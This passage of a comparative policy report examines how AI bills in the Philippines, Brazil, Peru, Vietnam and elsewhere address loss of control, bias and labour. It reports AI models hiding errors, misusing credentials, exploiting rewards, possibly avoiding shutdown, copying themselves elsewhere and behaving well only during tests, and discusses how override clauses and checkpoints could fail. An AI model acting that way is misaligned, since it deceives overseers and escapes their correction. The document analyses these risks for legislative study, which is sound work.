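Section 27 comes closer to Cayetano's fear about infrastructure. Operators of power grids, water services, telecommunications and mass transport would have to report any AI system that affects safety or continuity, and test it in simulated emergencies under the Bureau's supervision. People would have to be able to override the system "at all decision layers". Operators would also have to report AI incidents after a serious disruption.

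These duties could prevent an ordinary disaster, such as a faulty program that cuts power to half of Luzon and does not respond to the engineers' commands. They would do less against a hostile system that broke in from outside, because they apply to AI that the operator uses, and engineers who can override that AI may have no control over the intruder's. Even so, a utility that had practised running the grid by hand would probably recover faster from either problem.

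#### The AI Safety Research Fund

Section 43 would create an AI Safety Research Fund to support "academic and policy research on long-term risks and safeguards", independent evaluations of safety and bias, safety benchmarks for national use, and grants for adversarial testing. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, and it could help the Bureau find AI agents that do not shut down when instructed.

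The bill does not define long-term risks. A study of superintelligence would qualify, but so might one of AI's effects on pensions. The bill also sets no minimum budget for the fund. Congress would decide the amount each year, so the fund could exist in law for years without paying for any research.

### How unusual the two bills are

These are two of the dozens of AI bills before the Philippine Congress. Policy Observatory's website summaries of seven House bills mention education, deepfakes and job displacement, but not catastrophe or loss of control. However, the one-line summary of House Bill 57, one of the seven, leaves out section 20(c), so other bills may contain similar clauses that their summaries omit. For instance, the sponsors' note to House Bill 13, the *Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act*, presents the bill as prohibiting autonomous weapons systems.

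Some politicians speak urgently about a different danger, people misusing AI. In February 2026 the Speaker of the Philippine House, Faustino Dy, called for ASEAN parliaments to work together against terrorism. Lalu (2026) quotes him saying of extremists who exploit AI that "these are not distant possibilities". Dy justified his concern with documented cases, whereas Cayetano's scenario has not happened.

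The Argentine entries on the Inter-Parliamentary Union's list are mostly about misuse and oversight. They include bills for a federal AI commission and a joint committee of Congress, and a resolution asking the security ministry to explain its new AI unit. Brazil's definition of systemic risk also leaves out loss of control. Lists like the Union's summarize bills in a few sentences and omit most of what members say in debates, so other legislators in the Global South may well have given warnings like Cayetano's.

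### Abungu's argument for caring about frontier AI

Cayetano says little in the note about why a Philippine senator in particular should worry about superintelligence. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, a research programme in Nairobi, makes a much fuller argument with four co-authors in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). They argue that future AI would do more damage in countries that already have weak institutions, armed conflicts or economies built on cheap labour.

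They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024, they expected the leading models to reach this level in five to ten years. They give Myanmar as an example of how fast a foreign technology can change a poor country. Less than 1% of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% did by 2020. Many gained information and work, but others used the new platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence.

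#### Lost economic advantage

Poorer countries often compete by offering cheap labour. If AI does the work for even less, foreign companies may bring that work home and automate it, starting with jobs such as telemarketing and IT support. Robots could later let them do the same with factory work. Most of the profits would go to the countries that own the AI, widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

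The worldwide decline in call-centre jobs gives this argument some support, though the Philippine industry was still growing in 2025. Current AI makes many workers more productive, which could keep them competitive for some time. That advantage would shrink if AI could do the whole job, as Abungu and colleagues expect. The effects would vary greatly between countries. A copper exporter might gain from a boom in data centres, while a country that exports call-centre services would lose.

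#### War

Abungu and colleagues note that Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. They fear that AI would make such wars more frequent and more destructive. A government that sends drones loses fewer soldiers and so faces less anger at home. Small groups could carry out attacks that once required an army, and automated systems could respond to each other's errors with rapid strikes. A highly capable model might also help an untrained person build a biological weapon.

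Abungu and colleagues argue that rebels in poor countries could get such systems even if they could not afford them, because foreign governments already supply weapons for wars abroad. Several countries have been accused of sending drones and arms to the sides fighting in Sudan. Smuggling and falling prices could spread the technology further.

This answer is persuasive for drones, which don't need a frontier model. The biological weapon is the clearest case in which a more capable model could add a new danger, but a country without armed conflict might suffer just as much from an epidemic. The claim that AI would make wars more common is also uncertain. Better surveillance might deter some attacks, and Abungu and colleagues do not estimate the net effect.

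#### Repression

A dictator needs many people to watch opponents, censor the news and break up protests, and some of them may refuse. AI agents could do much of this work cheaply and would have no conscience to stop them. Abungu and colleagues think countries with weak courts, poorly funded civil society groups and recent experience of dictatorship are especially vulnerable. They cite reports that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and activists.

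This claim has stronger evidence than most of their others, because the surveillance already exists. They overstate the historical part. They call it "infinitely likely" that leaders will feel emboldened to repeat what earlier rulers did for a long time, but their own list of former dictatorships includes Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, which have all been democracies for decades.

A law against loss of control would also do little about this danger, since a dictator wants AI that obeys him. A rule that humans must be able to override an AI system could even help him if he is the human in charge. Courts, privacy laws and limits on police surveillance would be more useful, and a national parliament can provide them if its majority wants to.

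#### Manipulation and culture

Highly capable AI might manipulate people more effectively because it would know more about them and talk more naturally. Abungu and colleagues expect such manipulation to work especially well in countries where people trust technology more and have less schooling. They cite a survey that found higher trust in AI in Brazil, India, South Africa and China than in richer countries, and an adult literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020.

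Neither figure measures how easily AI can manipulate someone. People who say in a survey that they trust AI may still reject a suspicious request for money. The research on education concerns belief in misinformation, and Abungu and colleagues say only that the same could largely be true of manipulation. Educated people may also use AI more often, which would give AI more chances to influence them.

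Their claim about culture has better evidence, at least for current models. Developers train these models mostly on text that overrepresents rich countries, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found much more secular values in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo than in the earlier GPT-3 and attributed the change to this later adjustment. They also argue that local fine-tuning (further training on local data) could do little to change a model's basic outlook. But if ratings could change a model's values as much as that study found, Kenyan or Filipino ratings might change them too.

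#### Misaligned systems

The last step is closest to Cayetano's warning. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks good, but a reward can be badly designed and human raters make mistakes, so the model may learn the wrong goal. In one small example, a program wins a game by exploiting a glitch. A highly capable system with a wrong goal might avoid shutdown, gather resources and seek power, because these would help it achieve almost any goal. Abungu and colleagues think this could end in mass death or even human extinction.

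The first part of this argument has the most evidence, since researchers have recorded many programs that learned to exploit their rewards. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures support the next part. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the company's models hid errors and misused credentials in training and testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose two further incidents that it rated "critical" until months later. These cases are far from mass death, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. The claim that such a system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it still rests mainly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

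Extinction would also affect every country, so this step gives Filipinos no more reason to worry than it gives Canadians. Abungu and colleagues reply that it would be especially unjust for poorer countries to suffer mass deaths from a technology that mainly benefits richer ones. They add that many communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations. Both points explain why people there might object more strongly, but neither makes the catastrophe more likely.

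#### What they want governments to do

Abungu and colleagues expect little from domestic rules alone. People can get around a national block on an AI service with a virtual private network, and the computers that run the service are often abroad. The researchers knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated AI use in its own society. That was somewhat too pessimistic, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to suspend its use of Brazilians' personal data to train AI.

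Abungu and co-authors advise governments to act while companies are still developing the technology. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, include its risks in national policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments, although it is uncertain how much leverage such coalitions would have. Salceda's research fund could pay for some of this expert work. Duncan Cass-Beggs, one of the co-authors, gave a similar warning at a summit in February 2026, saying that the world was least prepared for AGI and superintelligence, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

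### The dispute over present and future harms

The main objection is that these bills import a remote worry from rich countries and take attention away from people AI is already hurting. A Philippine agency might be able to hire only a few people who understand AI. If they spend a year studying superintelligence, they cannot spend that year checking loan programs or helping women remove pornographic deepfakes. Abungu and colleagues concede that expertise and money are scarce in the Global South, while other priorities are "endless".

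The Inquirer opinion piece on AI legislation argues that the central bank should govern AI in lending and the labour department should govern software that manages workers, because each agency knows the risks in its field. It praises the National Privacy Commission for acting on a harm within its mandate. Senate Bill 25 would give a new commission exclusive jurisdiction over AI, which might take such cases away from experienced regulators or delay them while agencies argued over who was in charge. Congress could fix this by sharing the jurisdiction, without removing superintelligence from the bill.

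Supporters can reply that both bills address present harms and, if anything, leave too little room for catastrophe. The longest prison terms in Cayetano's bill are for crime, disinformation and unlawful surveillance. Salceda's bill would entitle displaced workers to retraining and let people appeal when a bank's AI refuses them a loan. It would also set prison terms for deepfakes, but not for deploying a system that nobody can stop.

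Several of the same powers would help against both kinds of harm. The Bureau could suspend a discriminatory hiring program or a dangerous agent, and the bill would protect employees who reported either one. But a test for racial bias shows almost nothing about whether an agent would copy itself to another computer, so someone has to pay for separate work. Money that Salceda's research fund spent on long-term risks would be unavailable for checking the software that Filipino banks use today.

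The charge that the worry is imported has some basis, since Abungu and colleagues rely heavily on research by Western scientists. But Manila has its own AI safety groups, and the risk-tier laws that many critics prefer come from Europe. Where an idea comes from also has little bearing on whether the danger would reach the Philippines. Most of the harms on Abungu's list, such as lost export jobs and police surveillance, are larger versions of problems Filipinos already have.

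Five to ten years is also a short time in the life of a law. The Philippines still relies on its 2012 Data Privacy Act, which Salceda says Congress did not design for AI that makes its own decisions. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it will probably still be in force when the systems that Abungu and colleagues describe are due to arrive. That is a good reason to give a regulator broad powers now to suspend dangerous systems, since those powers cost little until the regulator uses them. The case for spending much of a small budget on superintelligence is weaker, unless Philippine researchers can learn something useful that the large AI companies and foreign institutes would miss.

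## Whether catastrophic risk reaches the enforceable text

Senator Cayetano raised the danger of superintelligence mainly in an explanatory note, while Representative Salceda put his ban on AI systems that nobody can stop in his bill's clauses, where it could bind a company. A scale of five steps makes it easier to compare how far a text goes:

1. it does not mention the danger
2. its explanatory note mentions the danger
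3. its clauses name or define the danger
4. its clauses create a duty or ban with a penalty
5. it provides money or an institution to deal with the danger

A bill can skip steps, as Salceda's does. Nearly every bill creates an AI regulator, so an institution counts here only if the bill gives it a task related to the specific danger.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

| Text | Highest step | Reason |
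|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Duty with a penalty, by implication | Developers must manage "systemic risk" to rights, which could include mass death |
| Kenya's AI bill | No mention | The Senate's digest refers only to "severe threats", and the minister would set the criteria |
| Philippine Senate Bill 25 | Named in the clauses | Its scope includes superintelligence, but no reported duty applies specifically to it |
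| Philippine House Bill 57 | Money | A research fund would cover long-term risks, though the bill sets no budget for it |
| India's guidelines | Mention | They list loss of control as a risk, but the whole document is advisory |

Brazil's place is the most debatable. If only explicit wording counted, its bill would move down to the first step. One argument for keeping it higher is based on the criteria for deciding which other systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, these include harm that is difficult to reverse and systemic risks such as those to cybersecurity. A regulator worried about catastrophe could use both criteria, but the bill does not tell regulators to consider catastrophic risk.

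The scale rates House Bill 57 too highly, because the bill's fund might never receive any money and its list of crimes doesn't include violating its ban on unstoppable systems. The penalty in section 30 might still apply. Policy Observatory's *HB-00057* (2025) reproduces the section, which sets a fine of up to five million pesos and an immediate suspension for anyone who deploys a high-risk system without registration or review. The Bureau may give first-time violators a grace period if they have caused no substantial harm. A grace period is sensible when a bank files its papers late, but less so when a system's first serious failure could be irreversible.

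None of the five texts contains anything like the provisions on catastrophic risk that the US state of Illinois enacted in July 2026. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, developers of such models with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework from 2028 that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. An independent auditor must check every year that the company complies.

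### Bias and labour

| Text | Bias | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Duty with a penalty: people can demand that companies correct unlawful bias | Duty with a penalty, but only for software used in matters such as hiring and dismissal |
| Kenya's AI bill | Duty with a penalty: high-risk systems need a human rights assessment | Duty with a penalty: providers must assess job losses |
| Philippine Senate Bill 25 | Duty, by implication: high-risk systems need an impact assessment, which would normally cover bias | No mention in published accounts |
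| Philippine House Bill 57 | Money: the research fund would also pay for bias evaluations | Institution: the labour department would monitor AI's effects on jobs and lead training |
| India's guidelines | Mention: bias is a main risk, and existing laws are the remedy | Job losses are not among the main risks |

In most of these texts, the enforceable provisions address bias more than catastrophic risk, and the clauses on bias are more precise. House Bill 57 defines a bias audit as a systematic evaluation for discriminatory patterns across groups, and it requires banks to keep such audits for inspection. The bill also defines red teaming but does not require banks, employers or developers of high-risk systems to do it.

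This difference may arise because bias is easier to test for. An auditor can compare how often a bank's software approves men and women with similar incomes. Tests of whether a system would evade human control are newer and harder to interpret, so a legislator equally worried about both dangers might still find the clause on bias easier to write.

Labour protections only sometimes carry penalties. Kenya would punish providers who skip a workforce assessment. House Bill 57 gives displaced workers a "Right to Non-Obsolescence", which includes retraining, but sets no specific penalty for employers who ignore it. Provisions on popular subjects can also be dropped, as when Brazil's senators removed theirs on mass layoffs during negotiations.

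### The Philippine substitute bill

The Philippine House is a good test of which ideas survive when legislators combine their bills. The Manila Times reported that Representative Benitez, who heads the technical working group, had merged 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech (a speech to the chamber on a matter of the member's choice) into one draft. The House had about 40 AI bills in June 2026, so the draft does not include all of them. House Bill 57 is an obvious candidate for the merger, but published accounts do not list the 26 bills. Cayetano's bill is in the Senate and could have influenced the House draft only informally.

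#### What the draft contains

*Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the draft and compares the draft with opinions from a forum at the University of the Philippines. Section 14 of the draft sorts AI systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk tiers. High-risk systems need full registration and a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the required standards. Limited-risk systems need only a light notification, and minimal-risk systems are exempt from registration.

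Section 16 presumes that a system is high-risk if it involves biometrics, employment, financial services, education, social welfare, elections, disaster warnings or healthcare. Ana's loan would therefore fall into the high-risk tier. She would have the right to an explanation a layperson can understand, to contest the refusal, and to have a human review it. The draft divides responsibility among the companies in the supply chain by role, so the bank could not simply blame the firm that sold it the program.

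The prohibited uses include AI-generated abuse imagery and AI-enabled vote manipulation, according to The Manila Times. Penalties range from 100,000 to 10 million pesos and from six months to twelve years in prison, depending on factors such as company size and the harm caused. Companies also get legal protection, known as a safe harbour, if they can document that they followed recognized standards. This could weaken the law against new dangers, because a developer might qualify for protection before any recognized standard includes a test for loss of control.

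A Philippine AI Commission would enforce the law. It would be attached to the information technology department for administration and budget but make its own decisions, giving it more independence than the Bureau in Salceda's bill. Its initial funding would come from the department's existing budget. The Commission would have to meet certain readiness requirements before it could use its powers. This would protect companies from an unprepared regulator, but it could leave nobody able to enforce the law if a dangerous system appeared before the Commission was ready.

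#### Whether anything on long-term risk survived

The published accounts of the draft do not mention long-term risk, superintelligence, a safety research fund or a ban on autonomous systems that nobody can stop. This is only weak evidence that the drafters left them out, because Florano and colleagues organized their brief around 14 poll questions, on subjects such as penalties and the regulator's form, and none of the questions concerned catastrophe. The brief also does not list all the practices that section 7 prohibits.

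House Bill 57 would make a system's autonomy a reason to class it as high-risk, while the draft's eight presumptions of high risk all concern a field of use or, for biometrics, a type of technology. An AI agent that controls a company's servers and supplier payments could do great damage if it escaped control, but it might not fit any of the eight categories. Unless the Commission classed it as high-risk on other grounds, the company could use it with a light notification or no registration at all.

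The drafters kept a right to "meaningful human oversight". Florano and colleagues recommend that the bill specify how competent the human overseers must be, what resources they need and who holds them accountable. The oversight clause may therefore be fairly weak, even when applied to ordinary software.

One offence in the draft closely resembles one in Cayetano's Senate Bill 25. Using AI to commit, facilitate or hide crimes, or to cause harm, would carry a fine of 2 million to 10 million pesos and 6 to 12 years in prison, the same ranges as in her bill. The House drafters may have borrowed from it, or both texts may have a common source. Either way, the penalties for people who misuse AI seem to have spread more easily than her concern about superintelligence.

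The draft's general emphasis also differs from hers. It has more provisions on building AI than on restricting it, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress*. Legislators can still add a loss-of-control clause in committee, on the House floor or in the Senate. The Commission could also write rules on autonomous agents itself, since the draft gives it broad powers to set standards.

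#### The president's council

President Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026, before Congress acted. The order creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The Executive Secretary, one of his most senior officials, chairs the council.

According to Newsbytes.PH, the order also adopts a governance framework that covers ethics, standards, policy tools matched to the level of risk, and the resources to apply them. None of these areas specifically concerns catastrophe, although the council could develop tests for dangerous models as part of its work on standards. The president cannot create crimes by executive order, so the prison terms in the House draft still depend on Congress. But members may feel less urgency about setting up a commission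 now that a council exists, and they will have to decide how the two bodies relate to each other.

### Enacted laws in Peru and Vietnam

By January 2025, Peru was the only Latin American country with laws specifically on AI, according to an essay for Harvard's Carr Center by Smart and Montori, a human rights researcher and a physician. They found little in Peru's two laws that anyone could enforce. Law 31814 of 2023 promotes AI in public services from health to defence and refers to ethics and human rights, but has no safeguards for particular sectors. Law 32082 of 2024 covers consular services and does not define the ethical AI it calls for. These laws address even bias almost entirely through statements of principle.

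More of the substance of Peru's Law 31814 is in its implementing regulations, which the government approved in September 2025. The draft that the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed would prohibit systems of unacceptable risk and automatically treat some uses as high-risk, including employment decisions, credit scoring and the security of critical national infrastructure. Smart and Montori worry that leaving the details to regulations makes a law depend on each government's politics and may delay the rules until the law has little effect.

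Peru's other bills include an unusual proposal that AI "must not lie to a human being". Deception matters for loss of control because a system that misleads its operators is harder to correct. But Smart and Montori note that the proposal doesn't define deception by an algorithm or explain how the rule could be applied. It is unclear, for example, whether a chatbot that invents a court case has lied or only made a mistake.

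Vietnam has gone further. Its AI law took effect in March 2026 and uses risk tiers similar to Europe's, according to Tupaz and colleagues. The National Assembly left the list of high-risk systems to the executive, and the prime minister issued it in June. Simmons & Simmons report that the list covers six sectors: education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, the courts and transport. Transport has 31 entries, including highly automated vehicles and traffic signals. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before entering service. Most companies have until March 2027 to comply, and some existing systems in schools, hospitals and banks have until September 2027.

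The Vietnamese list includes software that decides whether to grant credit, which Brazil's bill omits. It also includes AI that controls transport and other critical technical infrastructure, so it could help prevent some large accidents. But the bulletin's summary of the list has no entry for frontier models. A very capable agent would need an assessment only if someone used it in one of the listed ways.

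Malaysia's proposed bill would assess risk by harm rather than by sector. The government's July 2026 consultation paper makes death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of fundamental liberty and breaches of written law the threshold for assessing risk. A frontier model that might kill people could meet this threshold whatever its use. But the proposal would ban only systems that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm. A system that creates a risk of harm without that intent would be high-risk and could stay on the market under conditions. Malaysia might therefore permit a model that could accidentally kill millions, although the new authority could set strict conditions for it.

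### Surveys of Latin American bills

Smart and Montori counted 79 AI bills in Latin America as of 24 January 2025. They searched official legislative databases for "inteligencia artificial" and excluded resolutions and communications. Peru had 17 bills, Brazil 14, Argentina 13 and Mexico 9. Legislators introduced 73 of the 79 in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

*Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* (Smart, 2025) reports 77 texts from 11 countries, with a cut-off three days earlier. The count for Brazil matters more than that small difference. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list, updated to May 2026, has more than 40 Brazilian bills. Legislators have introduced more bills since January 2025, but the two sources may also count differently. A keyword search can miss a bill that refers only to algorithms or automated decisions. It also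 counts a one-paragraph amendment on deepfakes the same as a complete AI code.

Smart mostly read the bills as introduced, so he would miss later changes such as the Brazilian Senate's removal of layoff provisions, or a clause on catastrophe that a committee added. He recorded whether each bill referred to the environment, human rights, transparency and several other subjects. His published list of variables does not include catastrophe or loss of control, so his survey cannot show how many bills address them. His paper opens by mentioning experts who call AI an "existential threat", but its subject is human rights and dependence on foreign companies.

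The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, chose a smaller sample. It compared at least one active proposal from each of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. It looked for general AI bills, bills that resembled the region's more advanced proposals, and bills with strong political support. All the proposals it reviewed take a risk-based approach, but that is partly because it was more likely to choose a bill resembling Brazil's than one that took a completely different approach.

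Some details in the comparison are also out of date. The Forum describes Brazil's preliminary risk assessment as compulsory for all systems, but Senator Gomes made it voluntary for most of them before the Senate voted.

The comparison quotes two definitions that bear on catastrophe. Colombia's bill would ban systems "capable of overriding human capacity". The rest of that definition concerns discrimination and systems that control or suppress a person's will, which suggests that the phrase does not refer to superintelligence, although it sounds that way out of context. Mexico's bill describes unacceptable risk as a "real, possible, and imminent threat". The word "imminent" would make the definition hard to apply to a danger that might be years away, and the bill does not explicitly ban systems that pose unacceptable risk.

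Legislatures have done more on AI since these searches. By June 2026 the Philippine Congress alone had at least 50 AI bills and resolutions, according to Tupaz and colleagues. Chile's lower house has passed a general bill, and Peru has issued its regulations. In April 2025 Brazil enacted Law 15.123, which raises the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI, and three months later Colombia raised its penalties for identity fraud that uses AI. Both acts are short additions to criminal law and concern people who misuse AI. Such laws are much easier to pass than a new system of regulation, which may be one reason why legislatures enact laws on present harms first.

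### Whether override clauses address loss of control

Legislators may have addressed loss of control without using the term. House Bill 57 defines human oversight as procedures and technical mechanisms that let people "understand, intervene in, suspend, or override" a system's behaviour where necessary, and loss of control is almost exactly the absence of such mechanisms.

Section 20(c) of the bill requires an "effective" mechanism for human intervention. A company that adds a stop button still breaks the rule if the button does not stop the system. Read this way, the clause makes a working override a condition of deployment and does not assume that AI will obey people. It could guard against a loss of human control without describing one, just as a law that requires lifts to have working brakes prevents falls without describing them. The general wording could also last longer than a reference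 to superintelligence, which lawyers might spend years trying to define.

Most oversight clauses, though, assume that correcting the system will work. Section 16 of House Bill 57 lets someone ask a competent officer to review or override an AI decision, and Brazil's Article 6 and the Philippine substitute bill have similar provisions. If a bank employee approves Ana's loan after the program has refused it, the program does not resist. Brazil's bill even waives human supervision where it is demonstrably impossible, though its drafters would not want to exempt a system because it evades supervision.

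Override clauses also depend on someone noticing a problem in time. In July 2026 Singapore's central bank and a group of financial firms published a paper on AI agents that act too fast for people to intervene in practice. They proposed checkpoints that verify an agent's planned action before the agent carries it out and keep the action within set limits, according to Simmons & Simmons. A very capable agent might get around the checkpoints too, but they do not require a person to react within a fraction of a second.

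The deployer may not have much control either. The Manila shipping company, for example, can use only the controls the developer built into its agent, and it would not know if the agent behaved well only during tests. This concern is not just theoretical, since OpenAI has disclosed cases of models hiding errors.

The sceptical reading is therefore right about most of these clauses, which deal with mistaken decisions and ordinary malfunctions. The main exceptions are section 20(c) and the infrastructure rules in section 27. Section 27 is more promising because it combines an override with simulated emergencies that the Bureau supervises. During a simulation, the Bureau could tell a power company's engineers to take control back from the AI and see whether they succeed. A similar test for general-purpose agents would make section 20(c) much stronger, especially if it checked whether an agent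 had left a copy of itself elsewhere.

### What legal texts cannot show about beliefs

Legislators whose bills omit catastrophe do not necessarily think it unlikely. In Peru, for example, Perú Libre, a party founded on Marxist-Leninist principles, introduced 9 of the country's 17 bills. Yet Smart and Montori found that these bills often promoted AI for market efficiency, state control and crime prevention, with little attention to inequality. If a party's ideology is this hard to recognize in its bills, a member's private fears about AI may be too.

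Drafters also borrow from foreign laws and policies. Smart and Montori found that many Peruvian proposals relied on the EU AI Act and on Spain's digital strategy. When a borrowed bill leaves out loss of control, the sponsor may have rejected the idea, or may never have considered anything outside the source text. A legislator can also copy a clause on autonomous systems without worrying much about them.

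Legislators also have tactical reasons for what they write. A legislator who fears human extinction may leave it out of a bill because she thinks only a treaty could help, or because she needs the votes of colleagues who find the idea absurd. Another may add an alarming note to attract attention. When Benitez told business leaders that "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk", he was defending his draft to people whose businesses might have to pay to comply with it, so the remark does not show which risks worry him most.

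A substitute bill is even harder to interpret because many people wrote it. Successive drafts and minutes from the working group would be better evidence than the final text. If they showed that someone had proposed autonomy as a ground for high-risk status and other members had argued against it, it would at least be clear that the House had considered the danger. Researchers could then survey members anonymously to find out whether they thought the danger was unlikely or just thought a Philippine law could do nothing about it.

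## Who supplies the expertise

Most legislators cannot test an AI model or write a technical definition, so they rely on outsiders. A law professor who writes the first draft of a bill chooses which harms it names before any senator reads it. A witness at a hearing has less influence, because senators can ignore the testimony. Advisers' professions or funders could explain some of the gaps in the bills, if they affect which dangers seem important.

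### Brazil's commission of jurists

Ana's rights under Brazil's bill go back to a commission of 18 jurists, which the Senate's president set up in February 2022 to help rewrite three earlier AI bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. According to *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post from the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, all the members had legal training because the Senate's rules admit nobody else to such a commission.

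Several members specialized in data protection or consumer law. Miriam Wimmer was a director of ANPD, which would later become the bill's main regulator. Bruno Bioni co-directs Data Privacy Brasil. At the last meeting, he said that the draft centred on the most vulnerable party, the person whose interests automated decisions affect every day, and gave credit and cash transfers as examples (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

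The jurists also listened to people outside their profession. The first of their twelve public panels had speakers from three federal universities, a software industry association and a technology policy institute, according to the Senado Federal programme. One panel covered levels of risk, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle, so a speaker could have raised catastrophic risk there. Another dealt entirely with bias and discrimination. The jurists received about 100 written submissions and held an international seminar. Their final report ran to more than 900 pages, and most of their draft went into Bill 2338.

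Critics complained more about the jurists' race and region than about their profession. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an open letter from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 groups, welcomed the commission but said it lacked diversity. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) notes that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members. By IRIS's count, about a quarter of the speakers at the hearings were Black, which Ação Educativa considers a partial remedy. But the speakers had no vote on the draft, and the jurists did not adopt the ban on facial recognition that civil society groups had asked for.

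### Brazil's hearings in Congress

The Senate committee that took over the bill in 2023 was made up of senators, so outside experts could take part only as advisers or witnesses. It held 14 sessions in just over two weeks and heard 83 speakers, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024). The subjects included industry, farming, finance, elections, the courts and cybercrime.

In June 2024 the committee's vice-chair, Marcos Pontes, asked for more hearings and proposed 27 witnesses. They included a few academics and representatives of Google, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), several startups and the telecommunications industry, but nobody from a trade union. Pontes also proposed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a session on promoting innovation. A year earlier Altman had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global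 priority, so an industry witness might have discussed catastrophic risk if a senator had asked about it.

Five guests, not including Altman, were listed for the hearing on self-regulation that September: a lawyer for CNI, the director of a technology policy institute, a lawyer who also taught, and representatives of two organisations in Washington. One of the two was the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies.

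The Chamber of Deputies held its own hearings in 2025. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, classified the speakers at the 11 hearings with outside guests. These are the percentages for four of the hearings and the average for all 11:

| Subject | Business | Government | Civil society | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
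| Governance, 6 August | 28.6 | 57.1 | 14.3 | 0 |
| National competitiveness, 12 August | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and supervised trials, 26 August | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 50 |
| Generative AI and copyright, 9 September | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Average of 11 hearings | 33.1 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 17.6 |

Rodrigues and colleagues give the academics' overall share as 15%, but their figures for the individual hearings average 17.6%, and with that figure the overall shares add up to 100%. The averages give small and large hearings equal weight. Rodrigues and colleagues also did not check whether the groups they classed as civil society spoke for corporate interests.

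The committee seems to have chosen its subjects first and then found suitable guests. Businesses dominated the hearing on competitiveness, and civil society groups dominated the second one on copyright. The committee did not hold a hearing on dangerous capabilities, which might have brought in technical safety researchers. Their absence may therefore be as much a result of the committee's priorities as a cause of them.

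The main topics were innovation, data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and the choice of regulator. The discussion came closest to frontier AI when speakers compared a foundation model to an engine and a product built on it to a car, and wanted separate rules for each. Such rules could let a regulator examine a powerful model before anyone had decided how to use it, but Rodrigues and colleagues present the idea as a way to assign risk and responsibility more clearly, not as protection against disasters.

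### The Philippine working group and the university forum

In the Philippines, Representative Benitez heads the group drafting the substitute bill and has been its main public advocate. His economic case for the law, reported in Watchmen Daily Journal's *Solon pushes legislative plan to accelerate AI adoption* (2026), uses the same $92 billion forecast as Salceda's note to House Bill 57. The Manila Times reported that Benitez presented the bill on 30 June to more than 300 delegates at a summit that a management association ran with the accounting firm KPMG.

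Two weeks later, his working group heard from Ebinezer Florano of the University of the Philippines, who presented the results of a forum his research programme had held on 26 May. At the forum, 120 people took part online and 18 in person. They came from companies, universities, civil society groups and government agencies, including the health and agriculture departments.

#### The panellists

Nine experts spoke on the forum's two panels. Three came from CirroLytix, a Philippine AI company, and one from an industry association for analytics and AI. Four were from the University of the Philippines, including a computer scientist and an industrial engineer. The ninth was Jan Llenzl Dagohoy of the group AI4PH.

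At least one panellist worked on AI safety. Dagohoy co-founded Safe AI Philippines, according to the UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance* (2026). CirroLytix's founder, Dominic Ligot, represents the Philippines on a British expert panel on advanced AI safety, according to Data and AI Ethics PH's *About us*. The organizers therefore had access to people who could have discussed dangers from frontier models.

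#### The poll

None of the forum's 14 poll questions was about catastrophic risk or how to rank the harms that a law should address. The working group therefore could not learn from the results whether participants feared a catastrophe.

Between 11 and 49 people answered each question. Florano and colleagues compare these numbers with 72 attendees, so many of the 138 participants may have been absent during the polling. The most-answered question was whether Congress should pass a framework law and leave the details to agencies. Forty of the 49 respondents said yes, which Florano and colleagues report as a strong consensus of 82%.

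Only 11 people answered the question of whether developers, deployers or both should bear the burden of compliance, and eight of them chose both. This was arguably the most important question for frontier AI, because the developers are mostly foreign companies and the deployers are often Filipino ones. Eight responses at an online event are weak evidence of what Philippine experts think about it.

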